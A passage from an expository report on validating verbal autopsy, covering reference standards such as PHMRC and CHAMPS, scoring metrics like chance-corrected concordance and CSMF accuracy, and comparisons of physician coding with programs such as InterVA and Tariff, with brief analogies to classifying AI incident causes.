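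Using one investigation method everywhere makes reports easier to compare but may hide the method's blind spots. The Swedish nuclear industry had used a single method since the 1990s, one that gives equal attention to people, technology and organisations. Its regulator commissioned *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) to survey the alternatives and learn how well the industry's method found causes by comparison.

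Li and colleagues' work shows how this could affect AI incidents. They started with a list of failure modes that covered only engineering failures, then added categories for use because many incidents involved the way people had used the system. The earlier list had no place for malicious use, which was the most common failure mode in their data. A language model that must choose from a fixed list can't make this kind of correction unless its instructions allow it to propose new causes.

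### Longer lists and leftover cases

A coder's measured accuracy also depends on how finely the list divides the causes. Ezell and colleagues divide three categories into 11 groups and then into 46 specific factors. Suppose a coder puts 80% of incidents in the right category, 70% of those in the right group, and 50% of those under the right factor. The coder's accuracy on the same articles is then 80% for categories, 56% for groups and 28% for factors.

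| List | Share coded correctly |
|---|---|
| 3 categories | 80% |
| 11 groups | 56% (0.80 × 0.70) |
| 46 factors | 28% (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50) |

The percentages are invented, but splitting the entries on a list can never raise this score. Anyone who identifies the right factor has also identified the right group, but a coder can pick the right group and still pick the wrong factor within it. Random guessing would also be right about 33% of the time with three options but only 2% with 46. Comparing the accuracy of two coders who used lists of different lengths therefore makes little sense.

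Merging causes can also hide disagreements about how many cases each cause accounts for. In KwaZulu-Natal, physicians and InterVA differed widely on how many people had died of HIV/AIDS and how many of tuberculosis, but nearly agreed on the combined number. But a short list of causes is less useful. Telling a college that its name reader failed because of a "system factor" does not help it decide what to repair.

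A longer list of causes should also shrink the "other" category, which is for known causes that have no entry of their own. It may enlarge the "unspecified" or "undetermined" category, which is for cases with too little information, because an article that supports a broad label may not support a precise one.

Coders can appear more accurate by marking hard cases as undetermined, a category that physicians reading verbal autopsies also tend to overuse. Suppose faulty instructions to the model caused 50 incidents and faulty data caused another 50. News reports contain less information about data, so a coder marks 25 of the data incidents and 5 of the instruction incidents as undetermined, then codes the remaining 70 correctly. Anyone who scores only those 70 will report perfect accuracy, even though the other 30 are unexplained. Faulty instructions will also account for 64% of the explained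 incidents (45 of 70), although they caused only half of all the incidents.

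## How verbal autopsy is tested against known causes of death

Early tests of verbal autopsy mostly took their reference causes from hospital records. Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2011) objected in *Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy validation study* that many of the hospitals kept poor records and had limited laboratories and scanners, so these tests compared one doubtful diagnosis with another. Their own study, PHMRC, named after the consortium that ran it, set a much stricter standard for a known cause. Researchers have since used its data to develop and test many coding programs, according to *Improving methods to measure comparable mortality by cause (IMMCMC)*.

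### How the PHMRC study established its causes

The study drew on hospitals at six sites in four countries: Andhra Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh in India, Dar es Salaam and Pemba Island in Tanzania, Bohol in the Philippines, and Mexico City. Before fieldwork began, a committee of physicians defined the evidence required for each cause of death. For breast cancer, the highest level of certainty (Level 1) required laboratory examination of tissue or cells from the tumour. A mammogram together with scans showing that the cancer had spread qualified as Level 2A. Treatment at a recognised cancer hospital qualified as Level 2B if the basis for the original diagnosis was no longer available. Setting these rules in advance left record reviewers less room for personal judgement.

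Fewer than a third of hospital deaths generally met the criteria, even in the most sophisticated hospitals. The team still collected 12,542 deaths: 7,836 adults, 2,075 children, 1,629 newborns and 1,002 stillbirths. Level 1 evidence supported 88% of the diagnoses, but only 82 of the 313 for cirrhosis and 13 of the 47 for adult asthma. *Using verbal autopsy to measure causes of death* (2014), which compared coding methods on the same data, reported the same results with and without the Level 2 deaths, so the weaker evidence does not seem to have mattered much.

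Interviewers then visited the families between six days and eight months after the death. The interviewers did not know the diagnosis, so they could not press harder for symptoms that fitted it, but the families had often heard it from the hospital.

The team planned to test 53 causes of adult death but tested only 34. It moved causes with fewer than 15 deaths into other categories. It also merged causes that the analysis often confused, including six causes of maternal death that became one. A coder who mistakes a fatal haemorrhage in childbirth for anaemia is therefore still marked correct, which makes verbal autopsy look more accurate than it would on the original list.

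### Scoring individual causes

The simplest score for a cause is its sensitivity, the share of deaths truly due to that cause that the coder assigns to it. To allow for lucky guesses, which are more common on short lists, Murray, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Robust metrics for assessing the performance of different verbal autopsy cause assignment*, proposed chance-corrected concordance (CCC). For cause *j* on a list of *N* causes, the formula is:

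CCC for cause *j* = (sensitivity for cause *j* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)

Someone who picks at random from a list of *N* causes will be right 1/*N* of the time. The formula subtracts this from the coder's sensitivity, then divides by the largest possible improvement on guessing. A perfect coder scores 1 (or 100%), a guesser scores 0, and a coder who does worse than guessing scores below 0. A sensitivity of 35% gives a CCC of 0.03 on a list of three causes, but 0.33 on a list of 34.

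The overall CCC is the unweighted average across causes, so oesophageal cancer, with 40 adult deaths in the PHMRC data, counts as much as stroke, with 630. A coder therefore can't earn a high score by handling only the common causes well. For the same reason, an overall CCC of 50% would not mean that the coder got half of all deaths right, even without the correction for chance.

Many older studies used Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for chance differently:

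kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of deaths that the coder got right. *P*ₑ is the share the coder would get right by assigning causes at random while keeping the same total for each cause. To calculate *P*ₑ, researchers multiply each cause's true fraction by the fraction the coder assigned to it, then add up the results.

Kappa therefore depends on the mix of causes, as the two hypothetical districts from earlier show. In both, the coder gets 80% of the deaths from each cause right, so the CCC is 0.60. In the district with 50 deaths from each cause, *P*ₑ is 0.50 and kappa is also 0.60. In the district with 80 malaria deaths and 20 pneumonia deaths, the coder attributes 68 deaths to malaria and 32 to pneumonia, so *P*ₑ is 0.608 (0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32). Kappa falls to 0.49, even though the coder is just as accurate on each cause.

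Kappa has the advantage of treating both sets of answers alike, so researchers can use it to measure agreement between two coders when nobody knows the true causes of death. CCC requires a reference cause for every death.

### Scoring the totals

CSMF accuracy measures how close a coder's estimated cause fractions are to the true ones. If *T* is the true fraction for a cause and *E* is the estimated fraction, then:

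CSMF accuracy = 1 − (sum of |*T* − *E*| over all causes) / (2 × (1 − smallest *T*))

The denominator is the largest possible total error, which a coder reaches by attributing every death to the rarest cause. If that cause accounts for 20% of deaths, the coder overestimates it by 80 percentage points and underestimates the other causes by a combined 80, for a total error of 160 points.

Consider a coder who makes the following estimates for three causes.

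| Cause | True fraction | Estimated fraction | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The largest possible total error is 1.60 (2 × 0.80), so the CSMF accuracy is 1 − 0.52/1.60, or 0.675. This score may seem respectable even though the coder more than doubled the share of the rarest cause and halved the share of the most common one.

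A cause-specific mortality fraction (CSMF) accuracy score can sound respectable even though guessing also scores well. Flaxman, Serina and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causes of death in populations*, calculated that assigning causes at random from a long list gives an average CSMF accuracy of about 0.632. Random assignment gives each of the *N* causes a share close to 1/*N*. If every possible mix of causes is equally likely, the true fractions differ from 1/*N* by a total of about 2/*e*, where *e* is roughly 2.718. CSMF accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of this total error to the largest possible error, which is close to 2 because the rarest cause has a fraction near zero. The score is therefore about 1 − 1/*e*, or 0.632.

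Flaxman and colleagues proposed a corrected score on which guessing averages about zero:

corrected CSMF accuracy = (CSMF accuracy − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632)

The coder in the example scores 0.043/0.368, or about 0.12, which overstates the coder's performance. With only three causes, guessing averages about 0.67 rather than 0.632, so the coder's accuracy of 0.675 is hardly better than chance. For this particular mix of causes, an analyst who ignored the interviews and assigned a third of the deaths to each cause would have a CSMF accuracy of 0.79, well above the coder's.

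The correction also matters for real results. Lozano, Lopez and colleagues (2011) report in *Performance of physician-certified verbal autopsies* that physicians coding adult deaths without information about medical care achieved a CSMF accuracy of 0.624, slightly below the chance level.

CSMF accuracy measures errors by their absolute size. Estimating a cause at 2% of deaths when the true figure is 1% counts the same as estimating another at 16% when the true figure is 15%, although the first estimate is double the true figure. A method can therefore score well despite large relative errors for rare causes. Murray and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that health budgets should follow the number of deaths.

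### Why one mix of causes is not enough

Testing a coder on a single collection of deaths can be misleading because errors may cancel out. In their paper on metrics, Murray and colleagues simulated a coder who always made the same kinds of mistakes on three causes, and varied only how common each cause was across 500 mixes. The coder's CSMF accuracy ranged from 0.37 to 1.00. They then simulated a better coder, who recognised 80% of deaths from cause A instead of 70% and matched the first coder on the other two causes. In 160 of the 500 mixes, the worse coder came closer to cause A's true fraction, so a researcher who tested both on only one of those mixes could have recommended the worse coder.

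Researchers train some verbal autopsy programs on one set of deaths with known causes and test them on another. If both sets contain the same mix of causes, a program can get the total for each cause right by repeating the proportions it learned.

Flaxman and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that ignores the interview and gives each new death the cause of a randomly chosen training death. If 30% of the training deaths are strokes, about 30% of its answers will be strokes. On a list of 35 causes, the program had a corrected CSMF accuracy of 0.945 when the test deaths had the same mix of causes as the training deaths. When the researchers drew the test mix independently, the score fell to 0.007. Such a program would be useless for detecting an epidemic, because it would keep reporting the fractions from its training data however many people the new disease killed.

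Physicians may be prone to a similar error. If they expect malaria to be common and many of the test deaths are from malaria, their estimate may be accurate even if they learned little from the interviews.

The PHMRC team dealt with both problems by creating 500 pairs of training and test sets. For each pair, a program randomly put 75% of the deaths from every cause into the training set and kept the other 25% for testing. It then drew a new mix of causes from an uninformative Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible mix equally likely. Finally, it resampled the test deaths to match this mix, using some deaths more than once. A cause might account for almost no deaths in one test set and more than 20% in another. Researchers usually report the median score across all 500.

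Allowing every mix of causes may make this test too demanding, as Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge, because real populations don't have just any mix. The test may also be too easy, because the training and test deaths come from the same six sites. Changing the mix doesn't measure how a program would perform in a country where people describe their symptoms differently.

### Hospital deaths and home deaths

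Every PHMRC death had a hospital diagnosis, but health ministries mostly need verbal autopsy for people who die at home. Leitao, Desai and colleagues (2014) warn in *Comparison of physician-certified verbal autopsy with computer-coded verbal autopsy* that the symptoms and what relatives remember may differ between the two groups. A program that performs well on hospital deaths could therefore do worse in the villages where people use it.

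People who die in hospital tend to die of different causes from those who die at home, but the PHMRC team's 500 test sets largely correct for this by varying the mix of causes. A harder problem is that relatives may repeat what a doctor told them. Murray and colleagues therefore made a second version of the data without diagnoses reported by the family, notes copied from medical records and death certificates, or the open narrative. Lozano and colleagues found that this reduced physicians' CCC for adults from 45% to 30%.

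The lower figure, 30%, is probably the better guide to what physicians could achieve in a village without a clinic, but it isn't a direct measurement. It could be too low because physicians without the narrative also lost information about the order in which symptoms appeared, which a family could have given without ever meeting a doctor. It could also be too high, because the remaining answers may still have been better than those of a family with no access to care. Relatives might have been more likely to remember weight loss, for example, if a doctor had asked about it. Murray and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of such an effect on memory and no clear way to test for it.

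Removing information from the interview also cannot undo the effects of treatment on symptoms. A patient given fluids for severe diarrhoea may never develop the sunken eyes that a family would otherwise report. The PHMRC team acknowledged that it could not investigate this because it had no way to establish the true cause when someone died without any medical care.

*Usefulness of the Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy* (Byass, 2014) raises a different concern, that some interviews do not match the hospital diagnoses. Hospitals recorded 458 women as maternal deaths, but the interviews for 90 of them (20%) did not report a pregnancy at death or in the six weeks before it. Families also said that 147 of the 1,001 babies recorded as stillborn had been born alive. Byass, who helped develop InterVA, argues that researchers should leave out inconsistent cases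 when they use the data to build other programs.

Removing cases in which the interview contradicts the hospital record seems sensible for training, since a program could otherwise learn that maternal deaths happen to women who were not pregnant. For testing, it depends on why the records disagree. If staff attached an interview to the wrong hospital file, the case should be removed. But a relative may not have known about a pregnancy or may have preferred not to mention it, and the same thing will happen in ordinary use. Removing those cases would make verbal autopsy look more reliable than it is.

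The hospital diagnosis could also be wrong. Studies in rich countries have found that doctors' diagnoses differ from autopsy findings in up to 25% of cases. Murray and colleagues reply that hospitals tend to order autopsies for the most puzzling deaths, and that agreement exceeds 90% after allowing for this. They expect even higher agreement for deaths that met their criteria. This is a good defence of the diagnoses, but the strict criteria may have made the included deaths easier than average to code. Patients with conclusive test results may have had more typical illnesses, or better-informed families, than the two-thirds or more whom the study left out.

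### Tissue samples as a reference

Few studies have tested verbal autopsy against full autopsy, which does not depend on what doctors found while the patient was alive. The review *Verbal Autopsy as a Tool for Defining Causes of Death* found only two, and they reached opposite conclusions. The CHAMPS network, which investigates child deaths, uses a less invasive procedure. With the family's consent, staff use needles to take small samples from organs such as the brain, lungs and liver, and also collect blood and spinal fluid. They do this within 24 hours of death, or within 72 hours if the body was refrigerated on the first day, according to *Deaths with preceding hospitalisations within 180 days in eight countries*. Laboratories then examine the tissue and test for more than 125 pathogens.

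A panel of specialists, including paediatricians, pathologists and microbiologists, reviews the results together with any medical records. *Overview and Development of the Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance Determination* (Blau, Caneer and colleagues, 2019) describes how the panel reconstructs the chain of events and names the underlying cause, following WHO's rules. The panel also grades its certainty on a scale adapted from PHMRC's. Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, tested three programs against the causes the panels found for 1,379 newborns and 1,080 older children.

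Tissue sampling often changes the diagnosis. *Clinicopathological discrepancies in the diagnoses of childhood causes of death* (Leulseged, Bethencourt and colleagues, 2024) compared the panels' conclusions with the diagnoses doctors had recorded for 881 children before they died, and found a discrepancy in 39.5% of cases. At a hospital in Malawi, researchers first used only medical notes to determine why 29 children had died. After they added research data and tissue results, their conclusions stayed the same for only one child, according to *The contribution of minimally invasive tissue sampling*. Ordinary hospital diagnoses would therefore have been a poor reference in these places, which supports PHMRC's decision to require more evidence.

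CHAMPS can also establish causes for some children who never reached a hospital. Leulseged and colleagues considered 1,454 children aged one month to five years, of whom 75 had died before reaching a health facility. The PHMRC team had no reference for deaths of this kind. *Uncovering Causes of Childhood Death Using the Minimally Invasive Autopsy*, a study of child deaths in the community in a poor urban area of Argentina, compared verbal autopsy with tissue results. Verbal autopsy identified 56% of the lower respiratory infections, but this figure is imprecise because only 59 children had both kinds of evidence.

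Unlike PHMRC's diagnoses, those of the CHAMPS panels can depend on the family's interview. Under the network's standards, a specific laboratory finding can qualify for the second level of certainty if symptoms that only the family reported support it. If relatives wrongly remember a fever, their mistake could influence both the program's answer and the panel's, so the two would agree more often than they should. Researchers could reduce this problem by using only Level 1 diagnoses, which require either highly specific tissue findings or a laboratory result plus signs that medical staff observed. They could not remove it entirely, because the panel would still have read the interview.

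Needle samples can also miss the cause of death. *Validity of a Minimally Invasive Autopsy for Cause of Death Determination* compares them with full autopsies of 112 adults in Mozambique. The two methods agreed on 76% of deaths overall, but on only 9 of the 16 that were due to neither infection nor cancer. A similar study of 54 children, *Validity of a minimally invasive autopsy tool for cause of death determination*, found a kappa of 0.70 for agreement on the broad category of disease. CHAMPS panels probably do better than the adult figures suggest, because the pathologists in the adult study had no clinical information.

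More laboratory data does not always settle the cause. Sensitive tests may detect several pathogens in one child, some of them harmless, and samples taken at one time cannot show which condition came first. The panel has to judge this from the medical records and its knowledge of local conditions. To check that panels judge alike, the network has them review a few of each other's cases. Pramanik and colleagues used only the underlying cause from each panel, so they counted a program as wrong if it named a later condition in the same causal chain.

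CHAMPS covers only stillbirths and deaths of children under five, in places with high child mortality. For adults, the PHMRC hospital deaths are still one of the few large datasets with reference causes of death.

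## Physicians reading verbal autopsies

Physicians remain the most common readers of verbal autopsies, according to *Population cause of death estimation using verbal autopsy methods*, which draws on 20 years of research in Ghana. Lozano and colleagues used the PHMRC interviews to test how well physicians do this. They gave 24 practising physicians three days of training, then assigned them interviews at random without telling them the hospital's diagnosis.

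One physician read each interview without the medical information or the open narrative. A different physician then read half of the interviews in full. The physicians filled in standard death certificates, and a program applied the international coding rules to find the underlying cause. The program rejected about a quarter of the certificates, and staff in Sri Lanka coded those by hand.

| Age group | CCC without medical information | CCC with it | CSMF accuracy without medical information | CSMF accuracy with it |
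|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 29.7% | 44.6% | 0.624 | 0.675 |
| Children | 36.3% | 47.8% | 0.632 | 0.682 |
| Newborns | 27.6% | 33.3% | 0.695 | 0.733 |

The CCC stayed below 50% in every age group, even when physicians saw all the available information. Their totals for adults and children were no better than guessing without medical information, and with it the totals scored only 0.12 for adults and 0.14 for children after correcting for chance. The figures for newborns look better partly because their list of causes had only six entries, and guessing scores slightly higher on a short list.

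When physicians got the cause of death wrong, they had mostly missed it altogether rather than written it on the wrong line of the certificate. When Lozano and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the true cause appeared anywhere on the form, the CCC for adults rose only from 29.7% to 31.8% without medical information, and from 44.6% to 49.1% with it.

Doctors with far better evidence also make mistakes. *Assessing quality of medical death certification* applied the same scores to the official death certificates of patients in Mexican hospitals. The CCC was 66.5% for adults and 38.5% for children. The physicians who read interviews that included medical information scored much lower for adults but somewhat higher for children.

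### Causes that leave a visible sign

Without medical information, physicians reached a CCC of 50% for adult deaths from road accidents, drowning, homicide, bites by venomous animals, maternal causes and breast cancer. They did very badly on pneumonia, kidney failure, diabetes, asthma, epilepsy and several cancers, including stomach, bowel and prostate. Scores for single causes ranged from −3% to 77.6%. With 34 causes on the list, −3% is the lowest possible score, so physicians misidentified practically every death from at least one cause.

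A relative needs no medical knowledge to report that a car hit someone, and few other causes of death could be mistaken for a car accident. Pneumonia is harder to identify because it shares symptoms with other diseases. For *Verbal Autopsy*, a study of child deaths in Uganda, Mpimbaza, Filler and colleagues asked physicians to help write down the rules they used to recognise common illnesses. Their rule for pneumonia required a recent cough, fever and difficulty breathing. Fever and difficulty breathing were enough for malaria, so every child who met the pneumonia rule also met the malaria rule, and a more skilful reader could not use those answers alone to tell the two diseases apart.

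A physician's skill affects accuracy, but less than the cause of death does. After allowing for the cause and the information available, the odds that a physician in Lozano and colleagues' study coded an adult death correctly ranged from 0.65 to 1.43 times the average. If an average physician would be right 40% of the time, the weakest would be right about 30% of the time and the best about 49%. That 19-point gap is much smaller than the gap of about 80 points between the hardest and easiest causes.

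Families do not always report a cause of death, even a visible one. *Validation of the Symptom Pattern Method for Analyzing Verbal Autopsy Data* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2007) found that in a Chinese study, only 73% of families reported an injury when the person had died of one. Physicians in the PHMRC study also did poorly at identifying poisoning, perhaps because relatives often do not see someone swallow the poison.

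Other studies found a similar divide. A validation study in six Chinese cities, summarised in *Ascertaining cause of mortality among middle-aged and older persons*, found that verbal autopsy worked well for stroke, cancer and transport accidents but less well for heart disease, chronic lung disease, diabetes and kidney disease. In the studies that Leitao and colleagues reviewed, physicians recognised on average 97% of deaths from road accidents, 82% of those from digestive cancers and only 32% of those from kidney and hormonal diseases. The figure for digestive cancers is surprising because the PHMRC physicians did badly on stomach and bowel cancers. The difference is probably because Leitao and colleagues used results from interviews that included medical information.

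### When the family repeats a diagnosis

The Chinese study measured how much physicians depend on families' medical documents or their memory of what the documents contained. Families could provide one or the other for 94% of the 2,089 deaths. Physicians who saw this information named the right cause in 69% of cases, compared with 38% for those who did not. Without the information, the share they got right fell by more than three-quarters for nine of the 23 causes, including diabetes and stomach cancer. For hepatitis B and acute pancreatitis, it fell to zero. Three physicians determined the reference cause from hospital records, so they and the families may sometimes have been repeating the same hospital diagnosis.

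Part of the accuracy that such tests measure therefore comes from a doctor who had already examined the patient and perhaps ordered a scan. The family remembered the result, and the physician who read the interview repeated it.

It is sensible for a physician reading a verbal autopsy to pass on a good diagnosis from the family if the aim is to find out why someone died. But the resulting accuracy won't hold where fewer people see a doctor. For example, if the physician is right 90% of the time when the family can repeat a correct diagnosis and 30% of the time otherwise, overall accuracy falls as fewer families have a correct diagnosis to repeat.

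| Families who can repeat a correct diagnosis | Deaths the physician codes correctly |
|---|---|
| 60%, as might happen among hospital deaths | 66% (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30) |
| 10%, as might happen in a remote village | 36% (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) |

A coder of AI incidents benefits in the same way when an article quotes an engineer's findings. The coder's accuracy on such articles would poorly predict their accuracy on articles that describe only what users saw.

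Medical information can also mislead. It made the PHMRC physicians less accurate on children's deaths from falls and adults' deaths from diarrhoea. In China, the families of 4% of people who had died of tuberculosis supplied medical information that mentioned lung cancer.

A family may also report a real disease that was not what killed the person, and diabetes is a plausible example. Flaxman and colleagues tabulated the physicians' answers for 2,702 of the PHMRC adult deaths. The physicians identified 86 of the 146 people who died of diabetes. But they also attributed 113 other deaths to diabetes, so only 43% of their diabetes diagnoses were right (86 of 199). Someone who sees only the physician's answer needs to know this percentage, which neither sensitivity nor CCC provides.

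### Physicians disagree with each other and with themselves

In the Ugandan study, four physicians reread some interviews three to nine months later, without seeing their earlier answers. They gave the same cause of death 83% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 67% to 89%, though the physician with the lowest rate had reread only a few. The physicians attributed 19% of these deaths to malnutrition on the first reading and 12% on the second.

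How often physicians agree depends heavily on the list of causes. In *Verbal autopsy coding*, Joshi, Lopez and colleagues report that two physicians agreed on the cause of 94% of 1,329 deaths in Indian villages, but the categories were as broad as "diseases of the circulatory system". *A comparison of physicians and medical assistants in interpreting verbal autopsy interviews* reports that three physicians who read interviews about 365 newborn deaths in Bangladesh all agreed on the cause of only 41.6%.

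*Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairs of physicians in Sierra Leone initially agreed on the cause of 58% of 11,920 deaths. For adults, agreement was 77% on malaria, 75% on road injuries, 34% on pneumonia and 20% on cancers. Malaria has no sign as distinctive as a road injury, but it is the leading cause of death in Sierra Leone, so both physicians may have expected it.

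Adding readers does not seem to solve the problem. Lozano and colleagues sent a tenth of the interviews to a second physician at the same site, then to a third if the first two disagreed. If all three gave different answers, the team recorded the cause as indeterminate. They say, without giving figures, that the extra readers did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

Lozano and colleagues argue that probability theory predicts this when a single physician is right less than half the time. If each of three physicians is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are right is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is 78% when *p* = 0.7, which is better than one physician, but 22% when *p* = 0.3, which is worse.

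The argument depends on discarding cases where all three disagree. If wrong answers never matched and the team picked one of the three answers at random in those cases, then with *p* = 0.3 it would be right 36% of the time, more often than one physician. In practice, wrong answers often match. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the interviewer wrote something down incorrectly, or the training favoured a particular diagnosis, every reader is likely to make the same mistake.

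Physicians did slightly better on interviews from their own site than on interviews from another country. Their odds of a correct answer on local interviews were 1.22 times as high for adult deaths and 1.71 times as high for child deaths. For adults, this would raise a physician's accuracy from 30% to about 34%. Knowing local diseases and expressions probably helped, but the team also had to translate narratives and death certificates before sending them abroad, and the translations may have lost some details. Local knowledge can also bias physicians if they keep diagnosing a disease after it has become rare.

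### Too many deaths in the "other" category

The PHMRC physicians put far too many adult deaths into "other noncommunicable diseases", the residual category for chronic illnesses. Their estimate of the category's share was too high in nearly all of the 500 test sets, and it did not rise when the true share rose. If physicians reported more of these deaths in one district than in another, a health ministry could not conclude that the first district really had more.

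By contrast, physicians without medical information almost always underestimated the share of deaths from asthma, and their estimates did not rise with the true share either. Physicians have to assign deaths they cannot recognise to some category, so when the residual category is too large, other causes are usually underestimated.

### The case for physician coding

Defenders of physician coding argue that better procedures produce better results. India's Million Death Study, which surveys a random sample of households nationwide, uses about 300 physicians who complete online training, follow written guidelines and can see a list of diagnoses that colleagues have often confused. As in the trial by Jha and colleagues, two physicians code each death and try to reconcile any differences, and a senior colleague decides if they can't.

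In *Performance criteria for verbal autopsy-based systems to estimate national causes of death*, Aleksandrowicz, Malhotra and colleagues (2014) report that the two physicians initially agreed on almost two-thirds of deaths between the ages of 5 and 69. Exchanging answers resolved about half of the rest, usually because one physician accepted the other's answer. The additional stages barely changed the share of deaths attributed to each cause. That could mean the original errors had largely cancelled out, or that the later stages repeated them.

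Other evidence also supports the study. A separate team re-interviewed 1,811 of the families, and the share of deaths assigned to each cause differed clearly between the two rounds for only three of 19 causes. Snakebite deaths also rose and fell with the rains, as expected. But a repeat interview can reproduce the same errors, as Aleksandrowicz and colleagues acknowledge, and snakebite is one of the easiest causes to recognise.

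The Million Death Study has no reference causes, and Aleksandrowicz and colleagues reject hospital deaths as a standard for judging deaths at home. They found that 15 of the 19 causes made up different shares of hospital and home deaths, even after they adjusted for age, education and other factors. PHMRC's varied test sets allow for such differences in shares, but not for differences in what families report. But if researchers reject hospital deaths altogether, they cannot tell how often the study's physicians are right.

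Leitao and colleagues also defend physicians, arguing in part that doctors diagnose living patients by interviewing them. But a doctor can examine a living patient, order tests and change the diagnosis if the treatment fails. Of the 19 studies in their review, 15 used causes assigned by hospitals as the reference, and the other four judged a program against physicians' readings of verbal autopsies. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the review's authors work on the Million Death Study, while several of Lozano's co-authors were developing programs that could replace physicians.

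Some studies report better results than PHMRC's. In one from Uganda, physicians reading interviews recognised 61% of children's malaria deaths and overestimated malaria's share of deaths by six percentage points. The reference was another physician's review of hospital records. Those records often contain few test results, so both physicians may have relied on similar symptoms and made similar mistakes.

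Bauni, Ndila and colleagues (2011) had a stronger reference standard in *Validating physician-certified verbal autopsy and probabilistic modeling (InterVA) approaches*, a study of 145 adults who had died in one Kenyan hospital. The hospital's doctors examined every patient according to a fixed protocol and had a well-equipped laboratory. Agreement between the verbal autopsies and the hospital diagnoses was moderate (kappa 0.52). The physicians who read the verbal autopsies identified the same five leading causes of death as the hospital, but attributed 9.6% of deaths to diabetes, compared with the hospital's 5.5%.

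The best result with a strong reference comes from São Paulo, where de André, Bierrenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of physician certified verbal autopsy using conventional autopsy*, compared one physician's readings with full autopsies of 2,060 adults. The CSMF accuracy was 0.81, or 0.49 after correcting for chance, compared with 0.12 for adults in the PHMRC study. These were not easy cases, because the autopsy service receives people who died of natural causes that no doctor could certify, and the sample contained no injuries, which physicians usually recognise best.

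The pathologists also read the family's narrative before deciding on a cause, which could have made the two sets of answers more alike. De André and colleagues tested this on 705 deaths and found that the narrative changed the pathologists' conclusion in only 6% of them. A more serious limitation is that they tested the physician on a single mix of causes, in which heart disease was very common, so expecting heart disease could have raised the physician's score.

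Even so, the physician made large errors on some important causes. Blocked coronary arteries accounted for 36.3% of deaths according to the autopsies but 26.5% according to the physician, and stroke accounted for 6.8% and 15.5% respectively. The physician also counted only half as many diabetes deaths as were found at autopsy, the opposite of the error in Kenya. Pneumonia was again among the causes the physician recognised poorly, but the physician recognised more than 40% or 50% of deaths from various cancers that doctors had already diagnosed and explained to the family.

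## Algorithms compared with physicians

A physician takes about 15 minutes to review a verbal autopsy, according to *Physician assignment of causes of death from verbal autopsies* (Rao, Kalter and colleagues, 2026). A program can code thousands of interviews in one run, at almost no cost. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether programs code as well as physicians. One large study ranked a program called InterVA-4 last, well below the physicians, while another ranked it first among six programs.

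### How a program turns answers into a cause

InterVA stores its experts' estimates of the chance that a family would report each symptom after a death from each cause. Suppose that only malaria and pneumonia kill children in a district, that malaria accounts for 60% of the deaths, and that a family reports fever and cough.

| | Malaria | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths in the district | 0.60 | 0.40 |
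| Chance that the family reports fever | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Chance that the family reports cough | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.162 | 0.288 |
| Probability of this cause | 36% | 64% |

The program multiplies the first three numbers in each column, then divides each product by the sum of the two products (0.450). Pneumonia comes out as the likelier cause, even though malaria causes a larger share of deaths, because cough is so much more common with pneumonia. But if malaria caused 90% of the deaths, the same answers would make it the likelier cause, at 77%. Users therefore need to adjust the program to local conditions, as Wen and colleagues did for Sierra Leone.

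This calculation treats symptoms as independent once the cause is known, and they often aren't. Suppose families report difficult breathing in 80% of pneumonia deaths and 40% of malaria deaths. If this family reports it too, the probability of pneumonia rises from 64% to 78%. If the questionnaire also asks about fast breathing, and the same children always have both, the second answer adds no information. The program would still count it as new evidence and raise the probability to 88%.

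Tariff uses scores instead of probabilities. It learns from deaths with known causes and gives each symptom-cause pair a score, or tariff, that is high if the symptom is a strong sign of that cause. Coughing up blood might score 8 for tuberculosis and 3 for lung cancer, while fever might score close to zero for both because it accompanies so many diseases. The program adds up the scores of the reported symptoms for each cause, then uses a ranking of the totals to choose a cause. A physician can check whether each score looks plausible, and the method could run in a spreadsheet.

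InSilicoVA builds on the same calculation as InterVA but also estimates how uncertain its answers are. In simplified form, it starts with a guess at the cause fractions and uses them to calculate each death's probabilities. It then draws a cause for each death at random, so a death with a 64% probability of pneumonia gets that cause in about 64% of draws. It calculates new cause fractions from the draws and repeats the process thousands of times. If malaria's share stays between 20% and 30% in nearly all the rounds, that range shows the uncertainty in its estimate. The range covers only uncertainty within the model, so it will be too narrow if the symptom probabilities are wrong.

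InterVA and InSilicoVA can disagree even when they use the same answers and the same table of probabilities. Nabukalu, Lutalo and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of verbal autopsy assignment methods to obtain adult cause-specific mortality*, applied both to deaths in Rakai, Uganda. InSilicoVA attributed 30.5% of men's deaths to noncommunicable diseases, InterVA-5 (a later version of InterVA) attributed 41.6%, and physicians attributed 46.9%.

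### Two large studies with opposite rankings

*Using verbal autopsy to measure causes of death* compared physicians with several programs on the PHMRC hospital deaths, which have reference causes. Three programs beat the physicians: Tariff, Random Forest (which combines many decision trees) and Simplified Symptom Pattern (which uses Bayes' theorem but allows for symptoms that occur together). The results below are for adults, from interviews that included medical information.

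| Coder | CCC | CSMF accuracy | CSMF accuracy corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three best programs | 49.2% to 54.1% | 0.764 to 0.770 | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Physicians | 42.2% | 0.680 | 0.13 |
| InterVA-4 | 23.8% | 0.625 | −0.02 |

Tariff also scored higher than the physicians overall for children (0.783 against 0.678) and newborns (0.817 against 0.719). Removing the medical information lowered the scores but in most cases did not change the ranking.

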